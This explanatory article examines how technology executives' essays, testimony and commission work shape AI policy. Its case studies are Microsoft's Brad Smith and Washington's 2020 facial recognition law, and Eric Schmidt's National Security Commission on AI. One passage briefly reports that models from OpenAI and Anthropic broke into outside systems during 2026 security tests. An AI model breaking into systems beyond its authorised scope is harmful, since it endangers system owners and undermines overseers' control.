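# Technology executives as public intellectuals shaping the AI policy agenda

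## What executives' policy writing is and how its influence can be tested

Current and former heads of technology companies write books, essays, op-eds and government reports on what states should do about artificial intelligence (AI). By 2026 there were many such works, and they had grown long. On 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, published an essay of some 6,500 words. Wahba (2026) noted in *Tech CEOs are writing 6,500-word manifestos. Who's actually reading?* that it was about ten times as long as his essay on "personal superintelligence" a year earlier. It was half as long as "Machines of Loving Grace", the 13,000-word essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published in 2024.

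Accounts differ on where the habit began. The BBC article behind Slashdot's *Why Are Big Tech CEOs Writing Long Manifestos About AI?* suggested it started with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 5,000-word manifesto of 2023. The newsletter Platformer traced it to a 2021 essay by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Axios' *The AI manifesto is having a moment* (October 2024) called such essays a "mandatory ritual" for AI leaders. The pace later picked up, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists four chief executives who published competing proposals between 14 and 28 July 2026: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, Amodei and Zuckerberg. At the time, the White House was finishing a voluntary process for reviewing the most capable models.

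Observers disagree about who reads executives' policy writing. Wahba thinks the executives are writing to each other, in a "closed loop" that includes investors and the reporters who cover them. The BBC doubted that the essays were reaching the general public, though they may never have been meant for it. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 6,542 words in Zuckerberg's August essay, with an average of 22.7 words per sentence and only one question mark, and concluded that it reads as a position paper. Officials notice what executives say, often with irritation. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno had written to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary", and that even officials who favour AI wished its leaders would talk less.

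The size of the readership probably matters less for influence than this argument suggests. One committee aide reading one page can lead to a change in the law, while an essay read by millions may not.

### Essays, lobbying, donations and testimony

An executive's essay is addressed to everyone at once, and nobody has to answer it. Companies also reach governments in other ways. Lobbyists contact officials on a client's behalf, donors fund candidates or groups that campaign for them, and witnesses testify before a legislature, where members can question them.

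US law distinguishes published essays from private lobbying. The U.S. Senate's text of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a "lobbying contact" as an oral or written communication to certain officials, on behalf of a client, about matters such as legislation, rules or government policy. The definition excludes speeches, articles and other material available to the public, testimony to congressional committees, and communications made while serving on a federal advisory committee. A chief executive can therefore publish an essay asking Congress for a particular law without making a lobbying contact. An executive who also meets officials privately may still not be a "lobbyist", because the Act applies that term only to people who make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for the client on lobbying over three months. An executive who lobbies for half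 a day in each five-day week spends 10 per cent, which is below the threshold.

In practice the four overlap. The Act's wider term, "lobbying activities", includes research that is intended, when it is done, for use in contacts with officials. So a paper that a company prepares for a meeting in a senator's office counts, but much the same paper written for a website may not. The same people also take part in more than one of the four. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, described a week in April 2026 when Altman published a blueprint for regulating AI, while technology executives had become a regular presence on Capitol Hill and their companies were starting to spend on elections.

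Executives' policy writing and their companies' lobbying also cover some of the same subjects. Amodei's proposal of 27 July 2026 asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips that reach China. In the quarter that had just ended, his company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying about export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology firm. Meta also allocated $65 million to electing state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites The New York Times. When a later law resembles an executive's essay, any of this activity might be the reason.

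### Agenda-setting, framing and regulatory capture

Agenda-setting means getting officials to treat a question as one they must act on, whatever they then decide. If a senator reads a chief executive's essay on AI and biological weapons, calls a hearing, and afterwards votes against every bill on the subject, the essay has still set the agenda. Influence of this kind is easy to miss. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives the case of a proposal that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups shaped the text before publication and have nothing left to ask for. An observer might wrongly conclude that the groups were powerless.

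Framing means describing an issue so that some responses look more natural than others. An official who thinks of AI development as a race with China will find it hard to argue for going slower, because that would mean falling behind. Executives frame the same technology in incompatible ways. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) summarises Zuckerberg's August essay as presenting the biggest risk as one government or company holding too much power over AI. Under that framing, releasing powerful models widely becomes a safety measure.

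Regulatory capture is the steering of public policy towards an industry's interest and away from the public's. One example would be a rule requiring developers to get a government licence before building or releasing certain models, if established firms had pressed for it and it kept newcomers out without improving safety. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture by two conditions that must both hold: the policy goes against the public interest, and it results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that no company asked for is therefore not capture, and neither is a good law that companies did ask for. Capture can also consist of rules that are too weak, or of no rules at all.

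Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of the companies and investors that accuse others of regulatory capture, because the accusation seems to serve the accuser's own interests. That is a good reason to ask the same questions about executives who want regulation and those who oppose it.

### Comparing a proposal with its author's interests

An interest comparison checks a proposal against the author's revenue, investments and rivals to see who gains and who loses. The essays are a poor source for these figures. PPC Land found that Zuckerberg's August essay does not contain the word "advertising", although Meta was earning $59.36 billion a quarter from ads. The comparison involves four questions.

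1. Does the firm gain? The gain can be sales or public money. It can also be a burden that falls harder on competitors than on the firm itself.
2. Does the proposal cost the firm anything? A developer that asks for a test it might fail is taking a risk. One that asks the government to require the tests it already runs is giving up very little.
3. Do rivals with other interests propose otherwise? In July 2026 Huang, who sells chips to people building models of every kind, championed open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Amodei, whose company sells access to closed models, wanted tighter controls on the chips and techniques that were helping China build powerful open-weight ones. Altman fits less neatly, since OpenAI sells closed models and backed investment in open ones anyway.
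4. Did the position move when the interest moved? This is the most telling of the four, and the hardest to answer, because it takes a dated record of both the firm's statements and its business over several years.

An executive may be sincere even if all four answers point towards self-interest. Someone already convinced that AI is dangerous may found a company to build it carefully, and from then on the laws she believes in will also serve her financial interests. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that worries about human extinction from AI go back decades, to well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, even if chief executives sometimes exaggerate them to promote a product. Paul Barrett's *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls the executives' apocalyptic talk a misdirection play.

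Economists call coalitions between people acting on principle and people seeking profit "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted bars shut on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the closures because they could sell more alcohol. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes in its account of the idea that such alliances "need not be cynical".

A proposal that matches its author's interest is not necessarily wrong. A locksmith profits from warning of burglaries, but we can check his warning by counting burglaries. With AI, the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Chalfant that governments are so far behind that they often do not know what questions to ask. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, agreed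 that officials should collect all the information they can from companies, but objected to letting the companies write the rules. The two positions are closer than they sound, and comparing proposals with their authors' interests is of some use to both sides because it identifies claims that officials should check against evidence from somebody else. But the lack of a matching interest does not make a proposal right, since even one that would cost its author a fortune can be a bad idea.

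### Ranking the evidence of influence

An executive has influence when his preferences help to cause the outcome, a definition the political scientist Dür follows. Influence in this sense is hard to show, because most available evidence shows only that an outcome followed a preference or resembles it.

Timing is the weakest evidence of influence. If an executive publishes an essay in July and a government order follows in October, the dates rule out only that the order led to the essay. Even that is uncertain, because officials may have told the executive in June what they were planning.

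Matching details are better evidence of influence than shared goals such as "safe AI", especially when the details are unusual. Two texts with the same odd threshold or the same sentence are probably connected, though both may have drawn on a third source. In October 2026 Anthropic put forward an AI safety bill that, as Curi reported, defined a catastrophic incident as one causing 50 deaths or more. If Congress one day defined catastrophe by a death toll, the match would be weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because California and other states had already done so. Dür calls comparing wishes with outcomes "preference attainment" and expects it to overstate influence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, likewise argue that a rule that suits one group does not by itself establish that the group captured the regulator. The large computational studies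 they review found, at best, weak associations between what commenters on draft US rules ask for and what the final rules contain.

Drafts, emails and minutes can show that a phrase moved from an essay into a bill, and the people involved can explain why they put it there. Following a decision step by step in this way is called process-tracing. Dür argues that it tends to understate influence, because documents are nearly always missing for some step and researchers take the gap as proof that nothing happened. Interviews can also be unreliable, since lobbyists have reason to boast of their success to their members or hide it from opponents, and officials like to insist that nobody influences them.

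A citation in a government document is weaker evidence of influence than it appears. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, apparently to build a record that would stand up in court. When a government report cites an executive's essay, the citation shows only that someone there read the essay, or at least knew of it.

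The strongest evidence of influence is a comparison with what would have happened without the executive's essay. That can't be observed, but it can be partly approximated by looking at the bills already pending when the essay appeared, the votes sponsors had already lined up, or a similar state where no executive wrote anything. Studies often don't make this comparison. Maria Green Cowles's 1995 work on the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of large European companies, is a well-known case for business influence on the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty that launched the single market. According to Dür's summary, Cowles relied on the industrialists' access to decision-makers, the presence of their ideas in the decisions, and timing. This is considerable evidence, but it doesn't establish what the governments would have done without the industrialists. Dür recommends combining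 methods, since process-tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it.

### Rival explanations

Executives may be echoing what officials already want. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks something like this happened to the AI industry in 2026. In remarks on the institute's website, she argued that public fear of AI had made it untenable for chief executives to oppose all regulation, and that their next best move was to put themselves "in the driver's seat". If Kak is right, an executive's call for rules may be a sign that rules were coming. Researchers can test this by looking for officials who took the same position earlier, or earlier bills that contained it.

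Executives and officials may also be reacting to the same event. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, matched the best American ones. Any rule that followed would have come after both these events and the July essays. Barrett reports that on 12 September, the day Amodei published an essay, neighbours in a New Jersey suburb were asking their congresswoman about "recursively self-improving" machines, meaning AI systems that help to build more capable successors. They had been reading about the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

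Parallel lobbying is the hardest of these to rule out, because the company makes the same request through its executive's writing and its lobbyists at once. Fortune (2026) calculated that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. The overlap doesn't matter for judging whether the company got its way, but it makes the writing's own contribution hard to identify. Usually only a drafter's own account, or a detail that appears in one channel and not the other, can settle that. Opponents lobby too, so an executive who seems to have achieved nothing may have prevented a worse outcome.

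Officials who worry about where a big company will invest may sometimes give it what it wants before it publishes anything or tries to persuade them. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) draws on a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they hardly lobbied. The measure is the leaders' own perception, and European pandemic policy is quite different from American AI policy.

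Counting the recommendations that became law can overstate a report's influence. Suppose a commission under a former technology executive publishes a report with 60 recommendations, and three years later 20 of them are law. The commission's admirers credit it with a success rate of one in three. A researcher then finds that 15 of the 20 were already in bills pending on the day the report was published. On this evidence, the report accounts for the adoption of at most 5 of its 60 recommendations, or one in twelve, and possibly fewer, because a think tank or a lobbyist may have suggested some of those 5 first.

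The 15 may still support the commission's case, since most bills die and a well-timed report can help a few pass. But the researcher cannot tell from the count whether this report did so without a sponsor's papers, or a set of similar bills that the report left out and that failed. The count also gives every recommendation the same weight. Dür warns that a group that wins on a fifth of its issues may have won on all the ones it cared about. If the 5 include a large new budget and the other 55 are mostly requests for further study, one in twelve could be a very good result.

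## Microsoft's Brad Smith and Washington State's facial recognition law

In 2018, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, asked governments to regulate facial recognition software, which identifies people by comparing their faces with stored photographs. Microsoft sold such software. Less than two years later, Washington State, where the company is based, passed a law that contained several of Smith's proposals and some of his wording.

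### From a list of questions to a bill

Smith made his first request in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), which he published on 13 July during a row over immigration. In June, critics had noticed a Microsoft marketing post about a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The post mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition. Smith replied that the contract covered email, calendars and similar office work. He also argued that elected governments should regulate companies, rather than leave unelected companies to regulate governments. He suggested few rules at this stage, but he listed eight questions for lawmakers, such as whether shops should have to post notices, and asked Congress to set up a bipartisan expert commission.

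By December he no longer wanted to wait for a commission. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, he asked governments to start passing laws in 2019. The laws he proposed would require companies to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and bias through an application programming interface (API), which lets another program send in photographs and receive the results. Qualified people would review the results before any decision with serious consequences for someone. Shops and websites would post notices, and anyone who then entered would count as having consented. Police would need a court order to keep a particular person under surveillance in public, except in an emergency.

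Smith returned to the subject in *Tools and Weapons*, a book he published with his Microsoft colleague Carol Ann Browne in September 2019. Its chapter on facial recognition takes its title from a question in the December essay, whether our faces deserve the same protection as our phones. Washington's legislators had considered a version of Smith's proposals that spring, before the book came out, but failed to pass it.

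That version was part of Senate Bill 5376, a general privacy bill. Smith hoped its testing rule would have effects beyond the state, telling a Seattle audience that if one important jurisdiction made companies open their software to testers, it would be open to testers everywhere, GeekWire reported. Legislators were also considering a stricter bill that would have temporarily banned government use of the technology. A Microsoft attorney argued at a hearing that the ban would block beneficial uses, according to Biometric Update's *Duelling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*.

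The privacy bill passed the Senate by 46 votes to 1 and then died in the House. Microsoft objected in *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019) that House drafts would have "effectively banned" facial recognition in many circumstances. Cornfield (2019), a local columnist, complained in *Seeking compromise on data privacy, Dems found controversy* that legislators had invited Microsoft, Amazon and Comcast, but not consumer groups, to help with the bill's language.

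In January 2020 Senator Joe Nguyen introduced Senate Bill 6280, which covered only the use of facial recognition by state and local agencies. Nguyen's bill passed, but the separate privacy bill failed again that year, partly because legislators could not agree on whether residents should be able to sue, as Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020) explains.

### The essay and the law, clause by clause

One way to look for an executive's influence on a law is to compare each of his proposals with the matching clause in the bill as introduced, then in the law as signed. The first comparison shows what the sponsor started from, and the second shows what others changed. Here the bill is the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 6280* (2020), and the law appears in the state code as *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*.

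| Smith's essay, December 2018 | Bill as introduced, January 2020 | Law as signed, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can test the software through an API | Included, but the vendor decides whether a test was valid | Included; the vendor no longer decides, and has 90 days to deal with unfair differences |
| Vendors explain the software's abilities and limits | Agencies explain them in a public report | Agencies explain them in a public report |
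| People review consequential decisions | Included, for agencies | Included, for agencies |
| Shops and websites post notices | Absent | Absent |
| Entering past a notice counts as consent | Absent | Absent |
| Police need a court order for ongoing surveillance, except in emergencies | Agencies need a warrant, but can get it up to 48 hours late in an emergency | Agencies need a warrant, a court order in missing-person cases, or urgent ("exigent") circumstances; the rule also covers real-time identification |
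| No proposal for public consultation | Agencies take comments and hold community meetings | Agencies also file a notice of intent first |
| No proposal on criminal defendants | Prosecuted people learn before trial that an agency used the software on them | The same |

The wording matches more closely than the table shows. Smith's emergency exception and the one in Nguyen's first draft share sixteen consecutive words, including "imminent danger or risk of death or serious physical injury to a person". Lawyers might have written this independently, since federal law on emergency disclosure of private communications uses similar wording. The testing clause is harder to explain that way, because both texts call for an "application programming interface or other technical capability", a phrase more natural in a software company's essay than in a statute.

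These matches are good evidence that the text came from Microsoft, but not that state lawmakers got it from the essay. Microsoft had announced in the essay that it would discuss the subject with officials in selected states, so its lobbyists could have delivered the same language in person.

Most of what the legislature dropped concerned business. Smith had wanted rules for shops and websites, but the law has none. The House tried to add stricter rules than his. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the House version required companies to get a person's consent before adding that person's face to a system, and it let injured people sue companies for at least $7,500 per violation. The Senate refused the House amendments, and neither provision survived the negotiations that followed.

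Other House changes survived in some form. Agencies must announce that they intend to use facial recognition before writing their report on it, and police cannot rely on a match alone to establish probable cause. The final law also omits the clause that let a vendor judge tests of its own product. It was the most company-friendly clause in the original bill, and Smith hadn't asked for it in his essay.

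### Who asked for the bill

The Next Web's *Washington state passes Microsoft-approved facial recognition laws* (2020) reported that Nguyen was both a state senator and a senior program manager at Microsoft. Washington's legislature sits for only part of the year, so it's normal for members to have another job. Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* described the law as "written by a Microsoft employee". That description fits Nguyen, the law's sponsor, but it could suggest that Microsoft assigned someone to write the law, which Nguyen's job doesn't establish.

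The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020) lists two people in favour of the bill at the Senate committee's hearing in January, Nguyen and Ryan Harkins of Microsoft. The House policy committee's hearing in February also had two supporters, Nguyen and Irene Plenefisch of Microsoft. The opponents included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington and defence lawyers, who thought the bill too weak, and the state's sheriffs and police chiefs, who thought parts of it too restrictive. Motorola opposed it in the Senate, and a trade association for security companies opposed it in the House.

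No other company or organisation spoke up for the bill at either hearing, which suggests Microsoft wasn't merely joining a popular cause, although nine other senators sponsored the bill with Nguyen and may have had their own reasons. This doesn't show that Microsoft put facial recognition on the agenda. Civil liberties groups had been campaigning for bans, and at least seven US cities had already blocked their own governments from using the technology, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*. Legislators would probably have had to decide what to do about facial recognition anyway, but Microsoft influenced the kind of law they chose.

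When Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on 31 March 2020, Smith published *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* for Microsoft. In it, he praised legislators for asking how agencies should use the technology as well as whether they should. He also thanked Senator Nguyen by name and mentioned that Nguyen worked for Microsoft.

Quartz found clauses on "meaningful human review" nearly identical to Washington's in bills in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota, on which Microsoft also lobbied. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology told Quartz that the resemblance was evidence of technology companies' influence, and that acting before calls for bans let the companies shape the debate.

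### A floor, or a substitute for a ban

The ACLU of Washington supported moratorium bills in 2019 and 2020. It wanted the communities most exposed to surveillance to decide whether agencies should use facial recognition at all, and it feared that a weak law would legitimize the technology's spread. It objected that agencies faced no penalty for ignoring the law. They could also use the software in decisions to deny someone housing or health care as long as a trained person had the authority to overrule it, even though people tend to defer to computers. The warrant rule covered ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking and real-time identification, but not many other uses. Inslee also vetoed a task force that would have included community groups.

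A year earlier, when the privacy bill failed, Microsoft had argued that residents would have been better off with basic protections that legislators could strengthen later than with no broad protection at all. Nguyen made a similar point on signing day, saying in the Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020) that the technology was already in use "without much concern for the moral implications". Even Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored the 2020 bill for a three-year moratorium, supported the final text, calling it "a sensible compromise" in the Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*.

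The law gave legislators an alternative to a moratorium, but a moratorium probably didn't have the votes. One had already failed in 2019, when no facial recognition law passed, and even the compromise, which Microsoft and several House critics supported, passed the Senate by only 27 votes to 21. The law also left room for stricter local rules. In June 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. The ACLU's argument about legitimacy is harder to test, because it concerns what agencies and legislators in other states would have done without an approved model to copy.

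### What Microsoft stood to gain

Microsoft sold facial recognition as an online service and consulted on it for customers. The December essay reported that in a federal evaluation of 127 algorithms, Microsoft's had consistently ranked at or near the top for accuracy. A company in that position has little to fear from a rule that lets outsiders publish comparisons, and the comparisons may even bring it customers.

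The testing rule was harder on Microsoft's rivals than on Microsoft. Amazon asked for a change to the rule in 2019, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Advocates For Washington State AI Regulation Bill* (2019). Witnesses at the House hearing in 2020 said it was unfair to small developers, who mostly built systems for government and did not make them available to the public. They wanted the option of taking part in the federal evaluation instead. The objection is fair, since an API would be an extra product for these developers but was already part of Microsoft's business. But a buyer can't check software for bias if nobody outside the company can examine it.

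Microsoft also had an interest in binding its competitors to limits it had partly accepted. Smith wrote in July 2018 that the company had turned down some customers because of the human rights risks. Without a law, another vendor could take those sales, which is what he meant by a "race to the bottom". FCW's *Microsoft president calls for government oversight on facial recognition* (2018) reported that he also worried abuse would put people off useful applications. Whereas a ban would have closed the government market, the law kept it open with conditions and left most of the paperwork to the agencies.

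Microsoft changed its position again in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Smith said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Bekker (2020), in *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police*, notes that IBM and Amazon had taken similar positions first, and that critics had then turned to Microsoft. The promise probably cost Microsoft little in existing sales, because Smith said it was not selling to those departments. But it gave up possible future sales, including in Washington, whose new law he had praised ten weeks before. Microsoft had argued against a legal moratorium but now adopted its own for US police departments, a change that public pressure explains better than any shift in its business.

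### The 2023 blueprint and the rules in 2026

Smith backed much broader regulation in May 2023. Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, for which he wrote the foreword, proposed that a new government agency license developers of the most capable AI models and the data centres that run them. Sam Altman had asked a Senate committee for licensing nine days earlier. The proposal matched Microsoft's interests more closely than Smith's position on facial recognition had. Microsoft owned data centres large enough to run such models and was a major investor in OpenAI, while a small developer would have found a licence much harder to get.

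Congress did not pass the licensing law proposed in Microsoft's blueprint. In Washington State, Microsoft's proposals had a sponsor and ready-made clauses, and legislators who disliked a moratorium could vote for them as the moderate choice. The blueprint had none of these advantages in Congress. It also called for a new agency, while the state bill mostly gave duties to existing ones. Any of these differences might explain the result, but two cases are too few to show which ones mattered.

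Washington's facial recognition law remains in the state code in 2026. Guidance from Washington State (2023) tells agencies to file their notice of intent, write the accountability report, and have decisions reviewed by at least one trained person with the power to change them. Congress has passed no general law on facial recognition, so Smith's condition for selling to police is still unmet. The state law does not bind federal agencies, including ICE.

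## Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Unlike Brad Smith, Eric Schmidt could advise legislators from an official post. Schmidt, the chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018. Before it closed in October 2021, its staff wrote reports and draft laws, and Congress adopted some of the drafts. Throughout his time as chair, Schmidt owned a large stake in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and was investing in other AI businesses.

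### Fifteen commissioners

Congress set up the commission in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2019, the yearly US defence law. Its task, which NSCAI's *Preface* quotes from the act, was to find ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for national security. Congress had therefore already decided that the country should advance AI and wanted advice on how. *The Bridge Builder*, Northrop's (2022) profile of Schmidt, points out that the mandate did not name China.

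Members of Congress nominated 12 of the commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Department of Commerce one, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). The commissioners served without pay and had a staff of 26 and a budget of about $5 million a year.

Mac Thornberry, the Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt, according to the membership list that NSCAI published. Other House Republicans picked Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. Adam Smith, a Democrat from Microsoft's home state of Washington, nominated Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's head of research. The Pentagon's choices included Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google's cloud division.

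Five of the commission's 15 members came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, counting Schmidt, who was still advising Alphabet when the work began. These firms were competing for Pentagon cloud contracts, including one worth $10 billion. Inside Defense reported that a sixth member, the venture capitalist Gilman Louie, sat on technical advisory boards at Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The rest were mostly scientists, academics and former officials, including the vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, and no commissioner came from a civil liberties group.

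Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, correctly told WIRED that lawmakers and agencies had appointed the members and that most were not from the technology industry. Congress wanted people who knew the technology, and in 2018 many such experts worked for companies that hoped to sell it to the government.

### Writing laws for Congress to copy

Schmidt later explained the commission's method in *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), the transcript of an event co-sponsored by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. A friend with a doctorate on commissions had warned him that most fail because people write a nice report, everyone admires it, and nothing happens. Schmidt's commission therefore aimed to get its proposals into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this act every year, even when it passes little else, so a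 clause attached to it has a good chance of becoming law. Schmidt credited Bajraktari with the idea of writing the legislation "on behalf of the Congress", which he admitted was "pretty arrogant on our part".

The commissioners also agreed with the House and Senate armed services committees to send recommendations in batches during 2020, while the committees were drafting the next NDAA. By September the commission had made more than 80. The final report followed in March 2021, with draft bills for Congress and draft executive orders for the president. At a hearing that month, Commissioner Mignon Clyburn offered members draft text "for your convenience and consideration" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Bajraktari then told Defense Daily that the commission would spend its last six months helping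 officials carry out the recommendations, focusing particularly on the next NDAA.

This gave the companies' executives an unusual way to reach legislators. The Lobbying Disclosure Act has an exemption for advisory committees, so Jassy could help write proposals for the Pentagon, whose business his company was seeking, without making a lobbying contact. Representative Mike Gallagher, who co-chaired a similar commission on cybersecurity, said at the 2023 event that his group had copied the drafting method because members of Congress like anything that makes their work easier.

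The method also leaves better evidence than an essay does, because the drafts and memos have dates. But when people work out a proposal together, it is hard to tell which of them thought of it. In his *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari wrote that members of Congress and their staff had "worked closely with us", and that government agencies had lent the commission employees.

### The final report

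The commissioners approved their 756-page final report on 1 March 2021. Its central judgement, as Schmidt and Work put it in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, was that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the data, computing systems and trained staff to use AI widely. They thought the worst shortage was of people. They also worried that a single plant 110 miles from China made most of the advanced chips.

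In *Joint Written Testimony*, the commissioners (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) called on the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. Another $8 billion a year would go to defence research, bringing the 2026 total to $40 billion, which Schmidt and Work called a "modest down payment". Rebuilding American chip manufacturing would take perhaps $35 billion more.

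They also proposed several new institutions:

- A Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, under the vice president, would write a national technology strategy and oversee it.
- A Digital Service Academy would teach students for free, and graduates would owe the government five years' work as civil servants.
- A national research infrastructure would give universities and start-ups computing power and data that only the largest companies could afford.

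On immigration, the commissioners wanted green cards for everyone who earned a doctorate in AI at an accredited American university, according to VentureBeat.

The commissioners proposed fewer measures to limit AI. Each national security agency would appoint a senior official for responsible AI, and agencies would assess the risks to civil liberties before using some systems. The United States would declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and would ask Russia and China to do the same. But the commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States". Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained to WIRED that they had not recommended a comprehensive privacy law. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU wanted Congress to put civil rights protections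 in place before agencies deployed the systems widely.

### China and the race

Congress may not have mentioned China, but Northrop counted more than 600 mentions in the final report. Schmidt and Work described the country as "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The commissioners thought it could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt was a little more measured at the meeting that approved the report. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* quotes him as saying that "we are ahead but that they are catching up".

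The researcher Jeffrey Ding, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, disagreed. He told Northrop in 2022 that the United States had an "enduring lead", that there was an incentive to exaggerate China's abilities, and that AI would not have a huge effect on national security or economics in the next decade. The last claim now looks wrong. The claim about an enduring lead is harder to judge, since half of the commission's decade remained in 2026, but the lead looked less secure that summer, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched the best American models.

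Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had a different complaint. He told Northrop that two people in a race are running towards the same thing, so it makes no sense to call China's use of AI awful and then say that America is racing China. Bajraktari replied that the competition was about values, and that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use. His answer makes the goal of the race clearer, but officials are still under pressure not to slow down.

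The commissioners did not want a complete break with China. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all technology trade. They also suggested regular high-level talks between the two governments.

The commission probably did not introduce the idea of a race with China to Washington. By 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had called AI the most important new technology for gaining an advantage over "near-peer competitors", the Pentagon's usual term for China and Russia. China's government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commission added a long list of recommendations for responding. Paul Lekas, who had worked on its staff, thought it had also "redirected the conversation around AI in a geopolitical sense".

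### What became of the recommendations

The commission's clearest success concerned the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which helped the armed forces adopt AI. The commission wanted the center's director to report to the secretary of defence or the deputy secretary, so that AI projects would not stall at lower levels. The House's draft of the 2021 NDAA already contained this change when Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) argued for it that September in *Joint Written Testimony*, and the final act kept it. The testimony mentions separate earlier bills on research and chips but none that proposed this change, so the commission may well have been the source.

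The commission had less success with a related proposal, made in March 2020, for a steering committee on new technology that would bring together defence and intelligence officials. The House's draft left out the intelligence agencies. A year later, Work was still asking Congress to order the Pentagon to set up the committee with intelligence officials on it.

Before the commissioners testified, Congress was already working on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a bill to coordinate AI research across the government. The House had put the whole bill into its draft of the NDAA. The commissioners said they shared its aims. They pressed hardest for a National AI Research Resource, which would provide academics with computing power and data, and praised a clause that set up a task force to plan one. The commission did not start the bill, but its support may have helped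 it pass with the rest of the 2021 act. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the research resource in January 2024.

Chip subsidies, which people often credit to Schmidt, have a longer history. They began with the CHIPS for America Act, a 2020 bill with versions in both houses. The commission endorsed the bill in a memo that July. By September, the House and the Senate had both put parts of it into their drafts of the NDAA, and the 2021 NDAA authorised subsidies for chip factories without funding them. In March 2021, the commissioners asked for about $35 billion. By then, VentureBeat reported, President Biden had pledged to support chip funding and ordered a review of supply chains. Congress funded the programme in August 2022 through the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion for factories and added a tax credit. The Endless Frontier Act, which the commissioners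 had cited in their 2020 testimony, was a forerunner of some of the 2022 act's research provisions.

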